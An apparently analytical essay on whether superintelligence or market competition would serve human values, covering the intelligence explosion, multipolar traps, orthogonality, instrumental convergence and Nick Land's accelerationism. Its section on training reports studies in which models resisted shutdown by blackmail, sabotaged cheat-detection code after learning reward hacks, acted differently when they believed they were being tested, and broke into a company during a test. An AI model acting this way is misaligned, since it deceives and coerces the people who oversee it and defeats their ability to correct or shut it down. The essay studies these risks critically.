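# Whether superintelligence or capital would serve human values, and whether a singleton could stop runaway development

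## The two processes and the question they raise

On some accounts, superintelligence and capital could come to steer the future without human direction. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Capital, in this sense, is the process in which firms invest, compete and reinvest their profit, so that whatever earns the highest return grows. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have worried about one or the other since the mid-twentieth century, and a few have welcomed the prospect.

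If machines come to design medicines, run power grids and plan the next generation of machines, or if markets come to determine almost entirely where the world's land, energy and labour go, will people be safe, fed and able to live as they choose? If not, could anyone stop either process?

Superintelligence and capital are both optimisers, meaning systems or processes that reliably push the world towards some outcomes rather than others, whether or not they have intentions. A chess program is an optimiser because it steers a great variety of positions towards checkmate. Natural selection is also one, though it has no intentions. A superintelligence would probably have goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. By contrast, nobody specifies the motivations of an economy.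 Its direction results from millions of separate decisions, and may be one that none of the people making them would have chosen.

### The intelligence explosion

The best-known reason for expecting a superintelligence to arrive quickly, if it arrives, comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

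Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but Yudkowsky's quotation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) ends just before the condition. The omission matters because most of the later dispute is about whether anyone can meet that condition. Good had already raised the problem in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM research lecture, where he said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

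He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have doubted this. Even if a machine can improve its successor, the improvements may not keep coming at the same rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has worked on the problem since around 2000, frames the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a machine improves when it applies its improved intelligence to itself. He borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows exponentially if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

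Yudkowsky sketches three cases. In a "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each gain in performance takes exponentially more work than the last. A machine that invests work *w* gets back log(*w*), and reinvesting that return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return rises from 6.908 to 6.915 and then all but stops. In a "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy over many decades, and machines raise the growth rate gradually as they take over more of the work. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and returns also come quickly, because the machine can rewrite its own software or acquire more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

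The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. The first critical pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are released late, when fission products decay. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same *k* on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to put a control rod back in. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy, and he adds that the machine case is worse in one respect, because a capable machine, unlike uranium, may look for ways round whatever obstructs it.

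An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea than a general speeding-up of the economy. Hanson modelled an economy in which computers can do skilled human work and concluded that output would double in a matter of months, even though nothing in the model is smarter than a person. Both an intelligence explosion and this faster economic growth would count as runaway development, meaning growth in technology or capability that feeds on itself and that no participant can stop alone. Good's argument accounts for the growth that feeds on itself, but competition is needed to explain why a participant who saw trouble coming could not simply stop.

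### Capital and the fish farms

Reinvestment drives the capital process too. A firm that finds a cheaper method earns more than its rivals, spends the surplus on expansion, and either takes their customers or forces them to copy it. The British philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, holds that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any revolution from outside could. One can accept this description without sharing his enthusiasm, but it leaves open whether the method that earns more is also better for people. In one simple case, it is worse for everyone, including the firms that use it.

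The case comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. The 2017 version is a repost, which he published for historical interest with a warning that it no longer completely matched his views. He first wrote it in 2010 and revised it in 2013, according to *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a critical reply. In his example, a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner, share a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month if the water is clean, but each farm's waste pollutes the lake enough to cost every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

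If *n* farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *n* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *n*. This gives the following profits, which match Alexander's.

| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm with a filter | Profit of a farm without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Alexander calls one of the owners Steve. When everyone filters, Steve earns $700 a month. If he switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he is $299 better off. The other 999 owners lose $1 each, which leaves the owners as a group $700 a month poorer. Each remaining owner would also gain $299 by switching off, however many others had already done so. Once more than 300 have switched off, even the owners without filters earn less than the $700 that everybody had at the start, but each remaining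 owner still gains by following. The process ends with all thousand farms earning nothing.

Alexander then has the owners try a voluntary pact. All sign except one, Mike, who collects $999 while the rest get $699, and the pact collapses for the same reason as before. Each owner has some reason to sign but a stronger reason to stay out while the others sign. Dividing the lake into private plots does not help, since waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's real-world example is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. By his account, no fisherman wanted to catch less because competitors would have caught those fish instead.

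Alexander later called this pattern a multipolar trap, and the name stuck. It is a competition in which each party gains by giving up something they all value, so they all end up without it. The lake is also an optimiser in the sense above, because it moves towards dirty water from almost any starting point, even though none of the thousand owners wants that.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to a later essay of his, proposes relaxing the assumption from 100 per cent selfish behaviour to 95 and expects a much happier result. The fish farms allow a rough check. On one reading, "95 per cent" means that an owner values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own. He would then count the harm to the other farms as about $50, against a gain of $299, and switch off his filter. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents to keep it running. The threshold falls as the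 harm reaches more farms: if his waste cost 6,000 other farms a dollar each, five cents would be just about enough. So whether a little concern for others can break a trap depends on how the gain compares with the total harm.

The lake becomes a case of runaway development only if the owners reinvest their profits, because otherwise nothing in it grows. With reinvestment, Steve's extra $299 a month would buy him more ponds, which would bring more profit, and the owners who kept their filters would hold a shrinking share of the lake. Similarly, a laboratory that fears the machine it is building might stop, but if it expects a rival to continue and take the lead, stopping looks like a loss, as keeping the filter did to Steve.

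### Three meanings of "human values"

Whether either process would serve human values depends on what "human values" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways. It can mean present preferences, which are what people want now, as shown by what they buy, vote for or ask for. It can mean preferences on reflection, which are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. It can also mean what is good regardless of anyone's preferences, though philosophers have never agreed on whether anything is.

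Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, uses an example to distinguish what people want from what they would want on reflection. He imagines a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters insist on the right and the Sinisters on the left. Both want fewer accidents but hold opposite, testable beliefs about which side is safer. A traffic controller built to satisfy present preferences has no good option, since splitting drivers between the two sides would be the worst arrangement. A controller built to satisfy preferences on reflection would find out which side has fewer accidents and send every car there, even though one party demands the opposite. The example is an easy case because the two parties share an underlying wish, and Yudkowsky admits that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argue only in such terms.

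Markets are good at satisfying present preferences, at least those of people with money. A tobacco company sells smokers what they want, but many smokers would rather not want it, so the company is aligned with their present preferences and fails by the standard of their preferences on reflection. Preferences on reflection can also differ from what is good, which is harder for the people who hold them to notice. Suppose that people, fully informed and after long thought, still cared nothing for the suffering of farm animals. A superintelligence that did exactly as they wished would be aligned with their preferences on reflection, but if such suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, the superintelligence would be doing wrong on an enormous scale. Conversely, a machine that pursued only the good might override what every living person wants.

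Some outcomes would not serve human values under any reading of the term. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The paper's title is a technical name for something close to preferences on reflection.

Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however far it has advanced beyond them. He does not mean obedience, since he writes that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly action even if all of its programmers had got that action wrong. It should still be sensitive to what the programmers intended, including how independent of them they meant it to be. This sounds closest to preferences on reflection, though it is also compatible with the view that there is a right answer for the machine to find.

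Land rejects human values as the standard for judging capital. A former doctoral student of his, writing in Prospect, recalls a talk at which an older professor asked how Land's argument might fit within human experience. Land answered that human experience was worth studying, but only as much as the experience of sea slugs. If he is right, showing that capital fails to serve people is no criticism of it. Most others in the debate call a process aligned with human values when it tends to produce what people want or what they would want on reflection, and a process can meet the first standard but fail the second.

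### Who raised the question

Apart from Good's, the main texts appeared within about twenty years of each other, and they come from quite different backgrounds. Land's *Machinic Desire* (1993), written while he taught philosophy at Warwick, described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" (quoted in Triple Ampersand, 2025). In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work on how to design a machine that would stay benevolent as it grew more capable. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), based on remarks from 2002, discussed a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level and the problems of competition that only such an agency might solve. His book *Superintelligence* (July 2014) argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control, partly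 because almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. At the end of that month, Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought together the worries about competition and control. It listed fourteen multipolar traps, including the fish farms, and proposed a superintelligence that shares human values as the way out.

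## The argument that a superintelligence would pursue alien goals

Alexander's solution works only if the superintelligence shares human values. The argument that it probably would not share them has five premises, and each supports a different conclusion.

1. Intelligence does not fix final goals, meaning what an agent seeks for its own sake. If this is true, a machine would not become benevolent just by becoming very intelligent.
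2. Most final goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and resist interference. If this is true, a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still come into conflict with people.
3. Training does not reliably instil the goals that developers intend. If this is true, well-meaning developers could still produce a machine with the wrong goals.
4. Goals that are nearly right can still leave out something people care about. If this is true, a small mistake in the goals could be enough for a disaster.
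5. A superintelligence would be able to get its way. If this is true, people could not correct the mistake afterwards.

In this section, a goal is alien if a machine pursuing it to the end would give people neither what they want now nor what they would want on reflection.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis therefore allows for a machine that excels at all three but whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the decimals of pi. The reasoning is that planning works the same way whatever the goal, just as a route-finding program works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car.

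Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything without acquiring a new motive. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, since a strong enough existing desire could outweigh any motive that came with the machine's new beliefs.

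The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build them. People often confuse the two, perhaps because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". A car that only turns left is possible, but hardly any are on the roads because manufacturers do not want to make them and drivers would not buy them. Similarly, we can infer very little about what the first superintelligence will want from the fact that a superintelligent sand-counter is possible. We would need to know how machines get their goals.

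Developers try to pick useful goals rather than random ones. So it does not follow, as is commonly argued, that a superintelligence would almost certainly have unsafe goals because only a tiny part of all possible goals is safe for people. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument but calls it a fair concern that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. Bostrom lists the designers' competence as one basis for predicting what a superintelligence will do, though he thinks a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is an empirical claim about engineering, which the orthogonality thesis does not support, and he made it before there were language models that learn from human writing.

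Some philosophers would reject even the claim about possibility. Moral realists think there are moral facts, and some of them argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover these facts and act on them. Derek Parfit's example of a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference" shows the appeal of this view. The man cares about his future pains normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt and has made no factual mistake, but Parfit still thinks he is irrational. If so, perhaps a machine that cared only about paperclips would be irrational too, and a superintelligence would surely notice that.

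Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could be superb at planning his Tuesday operations. A superintelligence could likewise plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. A realist might answer that this reply depends on a convenient definition of intelligence. A machine that out-thinks people at everything would be good at mathematics and philosophy, and it would be strange if its reasoning failed in ethics. But a desire for paperclips need not lead to contradictions, as mistakes in mathematics do. The machine could also know all about human morality and use that knowledge to win people's trust. So the objection holds only if knowing what is right would move any mind to do it. Human beings are poor evidence on this question, since most of them already have some sympathy for others.

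The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more modest objection in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepts that a machine could master human moral philosophy and never use it to question its desire for paperclips, but he denies that this is trivial. In his view, anyone who uses the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide must give up the idea that education and knowledge make people morally better. He adds that the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocre, and that the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions.

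This objection is to the claim about likelihood, against which it has some force, but the historical evidence is weak. The exceptions were two of the founders of quantum mechanics, and it is easy to decide afterwards that the others were second-rate. All of these professors also had human emotions and a human upbringing for education to work on. A machine built from scratch would have neither, but a language model picks up a good deal of human culture from its training text, so Aaronson's point seems stronger for language models than for the machines Bostrom had in mind. Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but because he regards intelligence as its own end.

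### Resources and resistance

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine with an odd goal would interfere with people unless its designers took care to prevent it. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It cannot play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if nobody has given it a fear of death. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he predicts that such a robot would also break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources, much like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

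Omohundro expects several of these tendencies, which he calls drives. A capable system would try to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does later. It would protect its goals from change, because a machine that loves books would work against everything it now values if somebody altered it to burn them. It would protect itself. It would also gather space, energy and matter, because having more of them makes nearly every goal easier to reach. Bostrom has a similar list and calls this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would call that a drive.

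Neither of them claims that these tendencies are inevitable. Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he describes exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to its enemy as a deterrent.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and the actions that move an agent between them, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields as much reward as possible.

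Suppose that an agent can either let people switch it off permanently or stay on and go to room A or room B, where it will remain. Suppose also that only its long-run average reward counts, so all that matters is where it ends up. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states.

| Reward for being off | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
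| 3 | 1 | 2 | Be switched off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Be switched off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because two of the three final states require staying on, not because the agent values survival. With ten rooms, being switched off would be best in only one case out of eleven.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly the best result it can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent is off, its expected reward is 1/2. If it is on, it can pick the better of two rooms, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power, and is also the best choice for most reward functions.

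The theorem generalises this. One set of long-run outcomes "contains a copy" of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. When this holds and the remaining outcomes do not overlap with either set, Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Being switched off is a single state that leads nowhere else, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off.

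However, "most" here only means that the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards once. A designer who wanted a machine that accepts shutdown could choose one of the first two rows in the table. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect that functions which never encourage bad behaviour may be hard to specify. Their proof also covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal or able to observe everything. They say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power, and that they do not yet understand when seeking it would take power away from others.

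They also give a case in which the choice that gives an agent more power is not the best one for most reward functions. The agent can go to a junction that leads to three final states or to one that leads to only two of them. The first junction gives it more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But it is a longer route to the two final states that both junctions can reach, so going there is best for only a third of reward functions.

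Gallow makes a different assumption and gets a weaker result. The agent in the table cares only about where it ends up. A real agent might also care about how it gets there, and one that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to conquer the world. So Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose randomly drawn desires are about whole courses of events, including her own choices. He proves that in a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If she can either seize the world's computers or carry on as she is, the odds are even.

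When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average of several outcomes, and averages tend to lie near the middle, whereas Sia might find a single certain outcome very good or very bad. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite. The bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias also does not clearly favour survival, because a very disruptive machine might leave more to chance by surviving than by dying.

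When Sia has to make a series of choices, Gallow finds that she is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. The bias towards more choices fits the tree above. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology, and he concludes that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe "at best weakly". Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

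Assuming that Sia's desires are random is generous in some ways and harsh in others, because it ignores both the developers' efforts and the kinds of goal they are likely to choose. A machine built to finish long projects for a company probably has more use for money and computers than Sia does. I think the chance that such a machine would prefer to have less money and fewer computers is below one half.

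An agent also may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that to predict catastrophe from the usefulness of power, one has to show that machines would pursue power so far that people permanently lost theirs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that nation-states seek power but do not usually try to destroy every competitor, partly because they may care a little about the people in other countries. So whether a machine with a reason to seize power would act on it depends on what else it values, which depends largely on its training.

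### What training instils

Training can go wrong in at least two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when a simulated agent that lost points for every dry tomato it could see put a bucket over its head. They may also reward the right thing and still produce an agent with the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both agents were very simple, but experiments on language models have since produced more worrying results.

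Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and does not mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. A control model, trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, did not become broadly misaligned. The first model probably learned something about the kind of assistant that deceives its users and applied it elsewhere. The researchers chose harmful data on purpose, but they did not intend to produce a model that talks about enslaving people.

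MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used conditions closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Further training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in more independent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

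*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested whether models would resist being replaced. It placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company and let them read and send its email. In one scenario, the model discovers that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models would blackmail people in a real office. The models may also have treated the scenario as a story. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it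 concluded that it was being tested. This difference is worrying because good behaviour in a test would then be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

All of these models are now more than a year old. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the document that reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low", though this is a developer's judgement of its own product. Researchers, including Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), are also looking for ways to mitigate alignment failures, and the remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues found suggests that some failures are easy to reduce once noticed. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

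The evidence supports fairly well the premise that training is unreliable. It does not show that training usually fails, or that it fails badly enough for the rest of the argument to work. Thorstad points out that a machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, strictly speaking, but nobody would need to worry about it. The argument requires a machine that gives far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or one whose other goals could easily outweigh that concern. He thinks no known example of a goal generalising wrongly comes close to this.

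### Goals that are nearly right

The reply to the green tea example is that a small error in a very capable machine's goal may have large effects. Yudkowsky calls this the fragility of value, and *Value Is Fragile* (2009) illustrates it with boredom. A machine that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and have everyone relive it forever.

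A numerical example shows how capability makes the error worse. Suppose a machine controls a valley's water supply of 100 units a day. Its designers tell it to maximize the harvest, which grows with every unit sent to the fields, but they forget to mention that households need water too. Since people need both crops and drinking water, let their welfare be the square root of the fields' water times the households' water. Welfare is highest when the water is split evenly, and zero if either side gets none.

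| Water for crops | Water for households | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 46 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 46 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the fields get 30 of the 100 units of water. A machine that controls only a few of the canals might raise this to 50. The harvest would grow, people would be better off, and the designers would think they had chosen the right goal. A machine that controlled every canal would send all 100 units to the fields, leaving the households nothing to drink. Both machines have the same goal, but trials with the weaker one would not have revealed that the goal was a mistake.

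The omission matters because the fields and the households compete for the same water. If the households had their own well, the designers could have safely forgotten about them. But a superintelligence could find uses for almost anything, so fewer things would have a supply it didn't compete for. Giving it a more modest goal doesn't obviously help. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to recount them and make doubly sure, as long as doing so didn't set back any other goal it had.

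The designers could also rely on the machine to understand what they mean instead of writing the goal as a formula. Thorstad tests this with a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, which refused to consider infecting people and said that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Such answers make old worries about machines that take instructions literally look less serious, since a language model asked to run the valley would very probably take into account that people need drinking water.

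But an answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a system will do. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained behaved well in conversation and sabotaged code elsewhere. Bostrom's superintelligence would understand that people dislike tumours, but it might not care. Language models have shown that a machine can learn what people value from their writing. This makes it easier to aim training at those values, though the experiments above suggest that training can still fail to instil them.

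### Getting its way

A machine with bad goals is a limited problem if people can switch it off, as they can with today's chess programs. The argument therefore requires a machine powerful enough to stop people from switching it off. Its strongest form requires the machine to have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

An agent's power also affects the earlier premises. Bostrom points out that a machine which wants only the decimals of pi may cooperate with people while that gets it more decimals, but would change its behaviour as soon as it expected to get more by destroying humanity. A long record of good conduct while a machine is weak would therefore not guarantee good conduct once it is strong. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with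 a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power than for others. For example, a clerk who would like to run the country mostly does his job, because he would lose his job and gain nothing if he tried to seize power.

The possibility of rivals complicates this argument. Bostrom concedes that a superintelligence unsure whether it had powerful competitors would face strategic considerations that nobody fully understands. Trading with others might serve its goals better than fighting them. Whether the first superintelligence would have such rivals depends on how fast it improved and how far behind the other developers were.

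The argument needs all of its premises, so doubts about each one add up. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the premises of a similar argument, each conditional on the ones before it. He gave a 65 per cent chance that powerful systems with their own goals and plans would be feasible by 2070, 80 per cent that there would be strong incentives to build them, and 40 per cent that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive. He then gave 65 per cent that some of these systems would seek power in very damaging ways, 40 per cent that this would grow until humanity had lost all power, and 95 per cent that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 per cent, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. None of his six figures is below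 40 per cent, so a person can find every step fairly plausible and still think the catastrophe will probably not happen. Someone who gave each step 90 per cent would arrive at 53 per cent.

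## Land's claim that intelligence is its own end

Nick Land expects a superintelligence to outgrow whatever goal its makers give it. He thinks that as it became more intelligent, it would come to pursue intelligence for its own sake, and he welcomes this. Bostrom, by contrast, holds that a machine could be brilliant and still have making paperclips as its only goal, so the makers' choice of goal could decide the whole future. Land argued for his view in the 2010s in short posts on his blog, Xenosystems, which later became a book.

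### Means that become ends

In "Against Orthogonality", Land defines the view he opposes as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence" (quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, 2017), meaning that goals come from outside thought and direct it. Bostrom's thesis does require goals to be adjustable, roughly as a thermostat's target temperature is, but they need not come from outside thought. The target is a setting inside the thermostat, and its owner can still choose 15 or 25 degrees without making the device any better or worse at its job. So Land could be right that nothing transcendent directs a mind and still be wrong about what the mind would want.

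Omohundro expected almost any machine to seek self-preservation and resources, among other things, as means to some further end. Land replies that there is no further end, and that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence is that final values have only ever arisen in nature "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", the overgrowth of something that was once only a means. For example, animals that enjoyed food ate enough to survive, and some of their descendants now cook elaborate dinners for pleasure when they are not hungry.

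Pollack finds this plausible as a history of human values, including love and justice. But he objects that Land cannot know there are no purposes beyond nature. He adds that if there are none, people are free to choose any goals, and he would choose human ones.

Even if final values began as means, they are still final values, and they can work against whatever they once served. People who use contraception, for example, want sex without the children that made the desire useful. This history therefore shows how a mind can come to have ends other than survival and growth, a possibility Land denies. It is also weak evidence about machines whose makers choose what to reward.

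In "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that an advanced intelligence would have to act on itself as well as on the world. It would therefore examine its goals, and he doubts that it could still want paperclips after doing so. He points out that evolution failed to make people care about maximising their genes. Yudkowsky uses the same failure as evidence that developers will find it hard to give a machine the goals they intend.

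Evolution's failure to pass on its own "goal" supports Yudkowsky better than Land. It shows that minds may not adopt the goal of the process that shaped them, but Land needs to show that minds abandon the goals they actually have. Since Darwin, many people have understood why parents love their children, and few have loved their children less as a result. A machine could similarly discover that its desire for paperclips was an accident of training and not want to change it. It would have to judge the desire by some standard, and if it cared only about paperclips, the desire would meet that standard. People do revise their values when they think about them, but they usually have many values, which can conflict.

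Land's remaining argument, in "More Thought", is that a mind that works on its own intelligence will outcompete one that answers to goals from outside. This could be true even if no machine ever changed its mind, because the machines with other goals might lose. This is the strongest part of his case, and the later selection argument develops it.

Land holds that what he predicts would also be good, and he needs a separate argument for that. In "Intelligence and the Good", he says that any struggle towards greater intelligence is good in itself, and he explains "good" as "self-improving". But nobody concludes that a tumour's growth is good because the tumour is good at growing. Land is right that the prospect of human doom does not show his prediction to be false, but it is an excellent reason not to welcome what he predicts.

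People can also accept the prediction and disagree about what to do. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a reposted magazine profile, Land believes that superintelligence will kill us all, and some of his followers in San Francisco want to bring it about as fast as possible. Someone else could share Land's belief and campaign for a ban.

### Gandhi's two pills

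Land's best argument that we should want intelligence above everything else is in "Will-to-Think", where he rewrites a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. The example is meant to show why a machine would protect its goals, as Omohundro expected.

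Land thinks this makes the problem too easy, because the murder pill gives Gandhi nothing he could want. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot predict the changes, because only the pill would make him intelligent enough to do so. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He asks whether we trust anything above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and he says that any answer but "no" is self-contradictory and historically unsustainable.

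Refusing the pill is not obviously self-contradictory, though. Gandhi could treat taking it as a gamble. Suppose he now does one unit of good a year, by his present standards, and the pill would make him ten times as effective. He will do ten units a year if he keeps his values, but if he loses them, the result depends on what the new Gandhi does.

| What Gandhi does if his values change | Worth by his present values | Chance of keeping his values needed to justify the pill |
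|---|---|---|
| Nothing he now cares about | 0 | More than 10% |
| As much harm as he now does good | −1 | More than 18% |
| Harm in proportion to his new abilities | −10 | More than 55% |

Gandhi might reasonably take the pill in the first case at quite long odds and refuse it in the last at even odds. He can make either choice by weighing the risk with the mind he has, without trusting intelligence above everything else or despising it.

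Land could object that these are the standards of the less intelligent Gandhi, who should not be the judge. But the new Gandhi's approval would not settle the matter either, because a Gandhi who had taken the murder pill would also approve of his decision. We can count approval in one case and not the other only if we assume that more intelligent minds have better values, which is what the thought experiment was supposed to show.

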